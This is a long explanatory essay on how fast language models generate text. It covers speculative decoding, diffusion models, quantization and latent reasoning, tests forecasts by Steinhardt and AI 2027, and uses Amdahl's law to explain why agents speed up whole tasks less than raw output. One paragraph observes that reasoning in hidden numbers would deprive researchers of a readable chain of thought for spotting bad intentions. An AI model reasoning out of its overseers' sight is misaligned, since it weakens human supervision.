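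Speculative decoding can be combined with fast chips, since speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model and fast chips shorten each pass. Nvidia proposes running the draft model on the LPX and the large model on Rubin GPUs, with only the draft tokens passing between them. Even if drafting took no time, the number of tokens the large model accepts would still limit the speed-up.

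### Multi-token prediction

A model can also draft its own tokens. In multi-token prediction, developers train it to predict the token after next as well as the next one, using a small extra module. The operator doesn't need a separate draft model, and the module adds little computation because it reuses numbers the main network has already computed.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model this way and reported in 2024 that the main model accepted the additional token 85% to 90% of the time. With one draft token, the formula gives at most 1.85 to 1.9 tokens per pass, and DeepSeek measured a speed-up of 1.8 times, so very little was lost to overhead. Predicting further ahead is harder because the module has to guess the fourth token without knowing for certain what the second and third will be.

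EAGLE-3 is a similar method that adds a small draft network to an existing model. The draft network also works from the large model's internal numbers, which carry more information than the text alone. AMD uses EAGLE-3 to serve MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from June 2026, and vLLM's developers list a custom version among their optimisations. The method is therefore already in commercial use, and some of the speeds providers report today may include it. If they do, multiplying them by another two or three for speculative decoding would count the same gain twice.

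### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A typical one starts with a block of blank positions and predicts all of them at once. It keeps its highest-confidence predictions, then runs again with those words in place to fill in more of the blanks. If it completes 256 tokens in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. Some versions can also change words they chose earlier.

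Words chosen in the same pass may not fit together. Suppose a sentence could name either New York or Los Angeles. If the model fills in both blanks at once, it might choose "New" for the first and "Angeles" for the second, since each is likely on its own. Filling in fewer words per pass avoids such mistakes but is slower. Each pass also does more arithmetic than an ordinary decoding step because it processes the whole block, so the advantage is smaller for operators who already fill their chips with large batches.

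Diffusion models can be very fast on ordinary GPUs. Inception reported 1,109 tokens per second on H100s for its small coding model, Mercury Coder Mini, in 2025. Its successor, Mercury 2, is about as fast, according to MEO Advisors. Google reported 1,479 tokens per second for its experimental Gemini Diffusion in May 2025, not counting a delay of almost a second before the text began.

Google's results also show that this speed came with lower quality on some tasks. Google compared Gemini Diffusion with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model that writes one token at a time. The two were about equal at programming, with 30.9% for Gemini Diffusion and 28.5% for Flash-Lite on one set of coding problems. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Gemini Diffusion scored 40.4% and Flash-Lite 56.5%. Flash-Lite was among Google's cheapest models, so Gemini Diffusion was far behind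 the best models even then.

It is hard to tell whether the weakness of diffusion models comes from the method or from developers spending far less on training them than on conventional models. Nobody has published a diffusion model of flagship size. The strong results in programming make sense, since code contains many predictable parts that a model can fill in at the same time, while a long argument contains fewer.

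### Getting more from each step

Developers can also speed up a stream by reducing the work each token takes or by making each step accomplish more. The simplest way is to use a smaller model. Under the square-root rule, a dense model a tenth as large runs about three times as fast. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, recovers some of the lost ability. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1 reasoning model solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6%, and a 7-billion-weight one solved only 55.5%.

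Storing the weights in fewer bits also makes a stream faster. Erdil calculates that going from 16 bits to 4 raises the best-value speed of Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the cost per token by two thirds. Quality usually drops only slightly at 4 bits, but Taalas found that 3 can be too few for a small model.

Developers can also leave out parts of the calculation. MiniMax-M3 uses only selected blocks of the earlier text. AMD says this cuts the computation per token to a twentieth of the previous model's when the text is a million tokens long. The method helps agents that have been working for hours but does little for short texts, and each token still has to pass through every layer.

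A more radical idea is to let the model reason without writing words. Normally a model has to reduce its work to a single token before the next pass can begin. A choice among 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas the top layer of Llama 3 70B outputs 8,192 numbers. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues at Meta fed the top layer's output straight back into the network, so the model could keep several possibilities open instead of committing to one word.

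The results were mixed. On a logic task that required planning, GPT-2 reached 97% accuracy this way, compared with 77.5% when it reasoned in words, and it needed less than a third as many steps. On primary-school mathematics it also needed a third as many steps, but its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 34.1%. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform.

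In 2025, Geiping and colleagues presented a 3.5-billion-weight model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. It did better on reasoning tests when it repeated them more often. Repeating layers makes each token slower and saves time only if the model needs correspondingly fewer tokens, so tokens per second would be a misleading measure of its speed.

Hidden reasoning would also be harder to supervise. Researchers can now read a chain of thought to look for mistakes or bad intentions, even if it is an imperfect record of what the model is doing. They would lose that record if the reasoning consisted only of numbers, so developers may have good reasons not to use the technique even if it works.

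### How far this could go

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues that a human-level system need not run at human speed. He starts from a demonstration in which a 70-billion-weight Llama model on Cerebras chips wrote a program in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to reduce the time, including shorter reasoning, programming languages designed for models, faster clocks, chips with the weights built in, and computing with light. He wouldn't be surprised if all ten together cut the time to 10 milliseconds, about as long as a virtual reality headset takes to draw a new image.

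The general claim is hard to dispute, since no law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought. The HC1 chip, which implements one of Gwern's ten ideas, already generates text about 5,000 times as fast as people speak.

The estimate of 10 milliseconds is much more speculative. It requires a 150-fold speed-up. Building the weights into the chip made the 8-billion-weight model 8.6 times as fast as on Cerebras, speculative decoding might double the speed, and hidden reasoning might cut the number of steps to a third. Together, these would give a speed-up of about 50 times. Even that is optimistic, because the gains may overlap and nobody has combined them in one system.

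Gwern gets the rest of the speedup mainly by shrinking the model. He imagines halving it a dozen times, which would reduce 70 billion weights to about 17 million. A model that small is unlikely to write programs as well as the original. He suggests running ten such models in parallel and choosing the best answer, but this helps only if at least one answer is right and there is a quick way to identify it.

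Methods that preserve the model's quality, such as SRAM and speculative decoding, have so far mostly made output about 2 to 15 times faster, and customers pay for the hardware these methods need. The higher speeds come from weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 225 times the speed of speech, Gemma 4 31B at about 1,000 times and Llama 3.1 8B at about 5,000 times.

Speed matters enough in some tasks that a weaker but faster model is worth using. Gwern gives the example of a robot hand that wins at rock-paper-scissors by seeing its opponent's move and reacting before the throw is complete, which takes very little intelligence. High-frequency trading is similar, since the fastest trader may take most of the profit. A difficult proof is different, because extra speed does little for a model that can't find the key idea.

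The loss of quality also shrinks over time when measured against any fixed standard. For example, gpt-oss-120b outperforms the GPT-4 of 2023. If small models keep improving, a model as capable as today's flagships could eventually run at thousands of tokens per second, but by then the best models will probably be larger or reason for longer.

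## Why later models could run slower, and how forecasts have fared

Flagship models write about 17 to 21 times as fast as people speak. Later models could run slower if developers make them larger, users give them longer texts to work from, the models reason at greater length, or operators who are short of chips run more streams on each chip. Most of these pressures grew in 2025 and 2026, but flagship speeds did not fall. The two best-known forecasts of model speed look reasonable so far, partly because of hardware that the forecasters hadn't counted on.

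### Larger models

Under the square-root rule, a model four times as large runs at half the speed. The leading companies keep their models' sizes secret, so the evidence on size is indirect. Models seem to have shrunk for a while. In mid-2025, Epoch AI described the models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as smaller and cheaper than in 2023.

That trend may since have reversed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running frontier models was rising 3- to 18-fold per year, because the models were getting bigger and reasoning more. It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from size. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) guesses from prices that GPT-5.5 is much larger than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion weights.

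Prices rose again with GPT-6 Astra, which costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra runs at 56 to 66 tokens per second, compared with about 54 for Sol. If Astra were 2.5 times as large, the square-root rule would make it 37% slower than Sol on the same hardware. Either Astra is not that much larger, or better chips and software offset the slowdown.

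Among open-weight models, total size has grown but the number of weights used per token has not. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, uses 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token, and Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of a trillion. Using only some of the weights for each token reduces arithmetic, but with large batches it barely reduces the reading of weights from memory.

A developer can also make each token slower without adding weights. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a "looped" model, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token. No model that Artificial Analysis had tested scored higher with fewer active weights. If developers of large models adopt this design, their models will produce better tokens but take longer to produce each one.

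### Longer prompts

Models now work from much longer texts than they did two years ago. Epoch AI puts the average request at about 6,000 input tokens, and the average from a coding agent at about 25,000. The median coding prompt in Microsoft's 2024 traffic was 1,928 tokens. Coding prompts have probably grown by less than the 13-fold difference between the last two figures, because an average is usually higher than a median and the services differ.

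Long prompts mostly reduce the number of streams a chip can serve. Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's Blackwell servers could generate at the end of 2025 if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. The same amount of output therefore takes 40 times as much capacity with the longest prompts as with the shortest.

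The wait for the first token also grows as prompts get longer. Epoch AI measured it for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, with reasoning switched off. For Claude Sonnet 5, every additional 10,000 tokens added about 0.13 seconds, however long the prompt already was. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same increase added 0.14 seconds at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. The fitted curve for GPT-6 Astra gives a wait of about 27 seconds at 850,000 tokens.

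The difference is probably because OpenAI's models rely more on full attention, in which the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. Developers can reduce the resulting delay. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 15 seconds at 850,000 tokens, compared with 17 for GPT-6 Sol, although it was slower on short prompts. The Codex agent stays fast by condensing its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens, but it may lose details that it needs later.

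### More tokens per task

Extra reasoning delays a model's result without changing its serial speed. The number of tokens used on a fixed task has been falling quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low effort setting got the same score with 5 million.

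GPT-6 Astra continued this trend. In Artificial Analysis' tests of coding agents, it used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum effort, and scored seven points higher. The reduction was probably smaller on the broader Intelligence Index, where Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol at 2.5 times the price per token. That implies Astra used roughly a third fewer tokens, if it cut input and output by the same proportion. OpenAI also estimates from simulations of latency that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with about 75 for Sol, which scored lower.

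Some of this efficiency may reduce quality. On GDPval-AA, a test based on professional work in 44 occupations, Astra took 24 turns per task, Sol took 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. Astra's rating was about 45 points below Sol's. It is reasonable to suspect that the shorter runs lowered the rating, though Artificial Analysis doesn't claim this.

Developers and users also use much of the saving for harder problems and higher effort settings. At maximum effort, Astra took 19.2 minutes per task and scored 57 on a later version of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. One setting lower, it took 9.4 minutes and scored 55. Customers can therefore often avoid the delay from longer reasoning if they accept a slightly worse answer.

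### Scarce chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold per year, while the capacity to generate them was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it mixes tokens from small and large models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* more recently estimated that supply, measured as capacity for running agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year, which is still well short of tenfold. AI companies also compete with their customers for chips. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

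An operator who is short of chips would rather run many slower streams than a few fast ones, but adding streams eventually stops increasing total output. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts generates more text in total as the number of users rises to about 870, the critical batch size. Beyond that, more users only slow each other down. With 25,000-token prompts, the critical batch size is 130 users. In practice, every step also has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, which makes somewhat larger batches worthwhile.

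Most large operators can probably fill their batches even when chips are plentiful. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) calculates that a rack with an economical batch of 2,000 streams generates about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of Google Gemini's traffic. If large operators already fill their batches, a chip shortage gives them little reason to slow their models further.

AI companies that are short of computing power can ration access instead of slowing their models. Anthropic lowered its usage limits at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which would tend to give those users faster text. A shortage seems more likely to make fast output from the best models expensive than to slow down all output.

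### The argument that better tokens take longer

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, another researcher on the economics of AI, have argued that these pressures reflect a general tradeoff between speed and capability. A program can produce random tokens very quickly, but each token takes longer when it has to meet a higher standard. Erdil thinks tokens also take longer as a system becomes able to do a wider range of tasks. Barnett saw no fundamental reason why the best compromise should be a mind much faster than a human one. He noted that people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 in a large fraction of cases even though it was slower, and he thought models were heading towards roughly human speed.

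Barnett accepted that some applications would favor speed over quality, but expected quality to matter more in work such as running a company. His guess, which he called speculative, was that people would settle on models within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed for such work, and that the AI might even be slower than a person for some very important decisions.

People tend to count a task as solved only once a machine does it in a reasonable time. Nobody announced that computers had mastered Go when programs played like good amateurs, although one could have described the same programs as superhuman players that needed far too long to move. The common objection that whenever a machine has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people is therefore close to a tautology, as one participant in these discussions pointed out.

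A more serious reply is that if AI makes technology advance extremely fast, the systems doing the work would have to think much faster than people. If the economy doubled every few weeks, someone would have to design and build new factories within weeks. If people need a year to design a factory and the economy doubles every two weeks, the designers would have to work 26 times as fast as people just to finish within one doubling.

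This reply shows what such growth would require, but not that it will happen. The two positions are also closer than they seem, since a factor of 26 is within Barnett's range. They conflict only if growth requires thought hundreds or thousands of times as fast as ours, or if the hardest decisions are made at human speed.

### What has happened since 2023

GPT-4 was indeed slower than GPT-3.5 when Barnett compared them. Steinhardt reported tests from April 2023 in which GPT-3.5 wrote about 27 tokens per second and GPT-4 about 8. Later flagship models have been faster than GPT-4 was then.

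| Date | Model, at standard speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 27 |
| April 2023 | GPT-4 | 8 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4-1106 | About 50 at release, later about 20 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 30–35 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 40–45 |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50–60 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 56–66 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56–69 |

The May 2026 figures are spot checks by Epoch AI, which warns that speeds vary a lot over time. Different versions of Artificial Analysis' pages list speeds from 45 to 71 tokens per second for Astra at maximum effort. The table therefore can't show whether speeds rose between May and October, but the sevenfold or eightfold difference from the GPT-4 of April 2023 is too large to be noise.

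So flagship models have not slowed towards human speed. Erdil and Barnett's trade-off holds at any one time, since the best models are usually slower than their smaller versions, but over several years improvements in chips and software can outweigh it. Developers have still used much of that progress to improve quality instead of speed, as one would expect from the argument.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

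Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) predicted that a typical large model in 2030 would write 5 times as fast as people think. He meant his range of 0.5 to 20 times to cover only the middle half of the possibilities.

Steinhardt set the human rate at 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second. That was about the rate of the unexpanded fragments of inner speech in Korba's experiment, and estimates of reading and listening speed were similar. To measure the models, Steinhardt's collaborator had them count upwards and cut them off after 100 to 1,900 tokens. Fitting a line to the times separated the writing speed from the delay at the start. GPT-4 wrote at about the human rate, and GPT-3.5 wrote about three times as fast as a person.

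Steinhardt then projected these speeds forward. Larger models would be slower. In tests of one family of open models, making a model k times as large divided its speed by about k^0.6, close to the square-root rule. But better hardware and software would make models faster, and companies would want them to write faster than people read. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt remained very uncertain whether models would get faster or slower overall. He settled on a factor of 5 because he thought further speed would bring little practical benefit.

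By his estimate of the human rate, the flagship models of October 2026 run at 6.7 to 8.2 times human speed. That is already above his central forecast, with more than three years left. The low end of his range looks too pessimistic, because speeds would have to fall by over 90% to reach it.

His number held up better than his reasons for it. He was right that commercial pressure would make models faster. He also expected larger models to hold speeds back, but models apparently shrank for a time after 2023. And he expected demand for speed to level off near the speed at which customers now pay several times the standard price to go faster.

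Steinhardt added that an operator could reach 125 times human speed by paying five times as much per operation. Under his rule for trading efficiency for speed, using the chips 5 times less efficiently makes a stream 5², or 25, times as fast, which raises it from 5 times human speed to 125 times.

This part of Steinhardt's forecast has not come true in the way he described. OpenAI charges six times the standard price for a version of Astra that is up to six times as fast, while the rule predicts 36 times the speed for that price. Prices include profit, but SemiAnalysis's measurements also showed speed costing far more than the rule predicts, which Epoch AI attributes to network delays. Steinhardt's own table of chips also gave reason to doubt the forecast, because the top speed at which a cluster could still use its arithmetic units efficiently was 12 times lower for the H100 than for the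 A100. Arithmetic had improved much more than memory.

Specialised chips have nevertheless come close to 125 times human speed, which is about 1,050 tokens per second by his rate. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, or 89 times human speed. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark exceeds 1,000 on the same hardware, but it is a lighter model. Willison had both Spark and the regular GPT-5.3-Codex draw a pelican on a bicycle, and the regular model took much longer but drew a far better pelican.

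### The speeds in AI 2027

The speeds in AI 2027 come from a supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the leading company to run its automated researchers at an average of 230 tokens per second in the first quarter of 2027 and 430 in the fourth.

Dean imagined a chip that the company would design for itself, with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes per second, about 200 times that of an H100. It would run a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. He then worked out two extremes:

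- For as many streams as possible, each chip serves 440 at once. It has to read 16 terabytes of weights and saved results for each step, so each stream gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.
- For speed, the company spreads the model over ten chips and serves only 10 streams. The chips read 5.3 terabytes per step at a combined 7,200 terabytes per second, which gives about 1,350 tokens per second.

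Dean assumed that the company would value speed and the number of streams about equally. The figure of 230 is close to 246, the geometric mean of the two extremes, so it depends as much on this guess about preferences as on the hardware. Speeds then rise through 2027 as the company buys more chips and shrinks the model to 2 trillion weights without making it less capable.

The supplement is inconsistent about how these speeds compare with human speed. Its summary gives 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, at the end of 2027. But at three quarters of a word per token, 430 tokens per second is about 320 words per second, or 32 times the assumed human rate of 10 words per second.

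The table compares both forecasts with speeds in 2026, using each forecaster's own human rate.

| Forecast or service | Tokens per second | Times Steinhardt's human rate | Times AI 2027's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2030, central estimate | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| Steinhardt, 2030, at higher cost | 1,050 | 125 | 79 |
| Dean, first quarter of 2027 | 230 | 27 | 17 |
| Dean, last quarter of 2027 | 430 | 51 | 32 |
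| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 56–66 | 7–8 | 4–5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 300 | Up to 36 | Up to 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | Up to 89 | Up to 56 |

At standard speed, the flagships of late 2026 run at 24% to 30% of the speed Dean expected for early 2027, but the premium services already exceed it. Dean was right that a company willing to give up some throughput could run a leading model at over 200 tokens per second. But neither service uses the in-house chip he described. Astra's runs on Nvidia's GPUs and Sol's on Cerebras hardware. The models probably have fewer than 10 trillion weights. Outsiders don't know how fast the companies run their own research agents.

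Dean's average figure of 230 tokens per second is more believable than his fast extreme of 1,350. His model has 250 layers, so at the faster speed each layer must finish in about 3 microseconds. Wang and colleagues measured 2.5 microseconds for a single exchange between H100s, and a standard layer needs several exchanges. Dean explicitly assumed that communication between the ten chips would not be a bottleneck. At the average speed, each layer has 17 microseconds, which is enough for four such exchanges and leaves some time to read the weights.

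## From tokens per second to time per task

GPT-6 Astra writes 17 to 20 times as fast as people speak, but on one test of office work at a computer it seems to be only two or three times as fast as a skilled person. Writing is only part of a task. An agent also waits for its tools, and often for people:

time per task = tokens written ÷ serial speed + waiting for tools, tests and experiments + waiting for people

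A higher serial speed shortens only the time spent generating tokens. Suppose an agent writes 12,000 tokens at 60 tokens per second, runs tests for two minutes and then waits five minutes for someone to approve the result. The task takes a little over ten minutes, and at 600 tokens per second it would still take more than seven.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors. Suppose a share p of a task's time goes to work that becomes k times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

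speed-up of the whole task = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

In the example, writing takes 32% of the time and becomes ten times as fast, so the whole task becomes 1.4 times as fast. However large k becomes, the task's speed-up stays below 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is about 1.5 here.

OpenAI's Ultrafast tier, with up to 14 times the standard speed, allows a rough test on real work. Er reports that Ultrafast completed tasks from GDPval, a set of professional assignments that OpenAI compiled, 5.6 times as fast from start to finish as the regular GPT-5.6 Sol. Both versions ran in Codex at medium reasoning effort. If the regular version ran at the standard speed and Ultrafast wrote 14 times as fast, then

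1 ÷ 5.6 = (1 − p) + p ÷ 14, which gives p ≈ 0.88

Writing would have taken about 88% of the original time, so even an infinitely fast model would have made the tasks less than nine times as fast.

Er doesn't say which tier was the baseline, but the standard tier is more plausible than OpenAI's Fast mode, which runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Ultrafast's maximum speed is 5.6 times Fast mode's, the same as the reported speed-up, so if Fast mode were the baseline, writing would have had to take up all of the time. That is unlikely for an agent that uses tools. The figure of 14 times the standard speed for Ultrafast is also a maximum. If Ultrafast averaged only 10 times the standard speed, writing took 91% of the time and the limit rises to about 11. Cerebras ran the test itself and sells the hardware, so an independent test could give a lower figure.

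Er's other comparison is harder to interpret. Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 needed 78 hours and 27 minutes. Ultrafast finished seven times as fast, although it writes 11 times as fast. The two models probably wrote different amounts, so Amdahl's law can't explain the gap between those two ratios on its own.

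### Where an agent's time goes

GDPval tasks may suit a fast model unusually well, because agents in other studies spent much more of their time on tools. *SPORK* (2026) timed agents on customer-service databases and two sets of web research tasks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared coding with answering questions from stored documents, and *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed coding agents from the moment their software started. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work.

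| Work | Source | Share of time outside the model | Limit with an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval tasks | Calculated from Er's figures | 12% | 8.7× |
| Customer-service databases | *SPORK* | 16% | 6.3× |
| Web research, two sets of tasks | *SPORK* | 19% and 37% | 5.3× and 2.7× |
| Coding tests | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 39% | 2.6× |
| Coding tests, with start-up | *AgentCgroup* | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8× |
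| Everyday coding requests | Zhu and colleagues | 60% | 1.7× |
| Questions about stored documents | *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | 62% | 1.6× |

The differences are large even within coding, partly because some of these measurements include start-up time and others don't. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) also found that agents spent most of their time running the model, mainly to generate text, but that tools took up a much larger share of the time in some kinds of work. A single figure for how much faster models speed up agents would therefore be misleading.

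Waiting times are also uneven. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average request took 4.3 minutes, but the median request took only 38 seconds. The median time was 29 seconds for generation and 0.3 seconds for tools. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of all tool time. A faster model would noticeably speed up most requests but save a much smaller share of the total time, because a few slow tests and programs take up so much of it.

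Some of the time spent in the model is also waiting. An agent's request took about nine model calls on average, each with its own wait for the first token. In the median Codex call, the model wrote 184 tokens, which takes three seconds at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. The estimated wait for the first token added another 3.1 seconds. If the wait stayed the same, writing 14 times as fast would only shorten the call from 6.1 seconds to 3.3.

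Developers can also shorten the other parts of a task, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated the software that connects Codex to a computer. OpenAI says the new software and model together completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Faster test programs and computers that start up sooner would also shorten tasks.

A faster agent could also use the time it saves to do more work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly by giving agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific work such as predicting the structure of RNA molecules. The extra time helped only when the agents had enough information about the task or ran on a capable enough model. Information made more difference than time or model size. The agents used open-weight models weaker than today's flagships, but a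 stronger agent that misunderstands its task would probably also waste much of the extra time.

### Human and AI times on the same tasks

The best-known measure relating AI to human working time is the "time horizon" that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon doesn't measure the agent's own speed. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and would have the same horizon whether it took ten minutes or ten hours over such tasks, provided it succeeded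 as often.

METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. It doesn't publish exact times, because they depend heavily on which company serves the model and how the agent is set up. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the people METR hires are new to each project, and someone who already knew the code could often finish sooner.

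METR attributes much of the agents' advantage to taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up less. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found the same pattern in other occupations. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time (about 8.5 times as fast) and 96.4% fewer actions. Each agent action took about three times as long as a person's, but it may be a whole program while a person's is a single click. This suggests that the agents finished sooner mainly because they worked differently.

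The advantage is smaller when agents have to use a computer the way people do. OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 professional tasks in ordinary desktop software, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). OpenAI's simulated times are about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make them about 2.4 and 1.3 times as fast as people. These ratios are rough because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and its times presumably include tasks that the models got wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also describes the human times as estimates for a skilled user.

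Astra writes only slightly faster than Sol, so most of its advantage comes from needing fewer tokens or steps. In the original OSWorld 2.0 tests, agents often took hundreds of steps, and they took more on tasks that take people longer. Human time predicted their success less well than it predicted their number of steps. Of the tasks that take people under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. An agent can spend a long time on a screen that a person understands at a glance.

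### People as the slow step

When a person has to check the result, the time spent checking limits how much time even an instantaneous model can save. *GDPval* (2025) considers an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an expert takes 404 minutes to do an average task unaided and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one. If every draft were good enough, the expert would finish 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.56 times as fast. With an instantaneous model, the figure would rise only to 3.7.

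Most of GPT-5's drafts were not that good. Graders preferred them to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redid the other 61%, the speed-up would be

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

An instantaneous model would raise this to 1.14. A model of the same speed that produced acceptable drafts 80% of the time would raise it to 2.1. Better drafts would help far more than faster ones in this workflow. The review time comes from people grading the work for the test, and a manager who knows the project might check it faster. But review would have to become many times faster before the model's 4.5 minutes mattered much.

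Agents also sit idle between requests while developers think or are away. In Zhu and colleagues' data, this took up 92% of the time that sessions were open, much of it because developers left them open for hours or days. With each gap capped at an hour, people still account for 64% of the time, tools for 21% and the model for 14.5%. By that measure, an infinitely fast model would make a session only 1.17 times as fast. Longer projects may involve even more waiting. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration.

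Companies can reduce the delay by asking people to check less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. Colleagues normally review these proposed code changes before accepting them. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

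The company kept up mostly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author.

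He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. For example, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes. But such evidence can miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most companies should expect.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, had these effects:

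| Output | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +180% |
| Projects worked on | +50% |
| Releases of finished software | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. A simplified version with one stage is

output = (a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × h^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

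where x is the amount of AI-assisted work coming in, h is human effort, both start at 1, and a is the weight on x. The exponent ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. With equal weights, doubling x raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of x raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with ρ = −1, under which unlimited x would double output. By this estimate, human effort is an even tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law would suggest.

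The number of releases may understate what developers gained, since one release can contain more improvements than before. But Demirer and colleagues also found that in four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately while total use of new apps didn't increase. Faster programming doesn't give users more time to find and try software.

These bottlenecks come from current ways of working, which companies can change. OpenAI says some of its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast now lets them go through several rounds in a day. Er quotes one of them saying that tasks now finish before he has time to turn to something else. Amdahl's law leaves out this benefit because it treats the time a person takes as fixed. Both accounts come from companies selling the service, and neither includes measurements.

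### Work where finishing first matters

Saving a little time can matter a lot when there is a deadline. During an outage, a company may lose money or customers every minute. OpenAI's engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs, look for the likely cause and help prepare a fix, while people decide what to do and deploy the fix. Er also recommends it to security teams responding to cyberattacks. Neither OpenAI nor Er says how much sooner any incident ended, so it's unclear how much time the faster model saves in practice.

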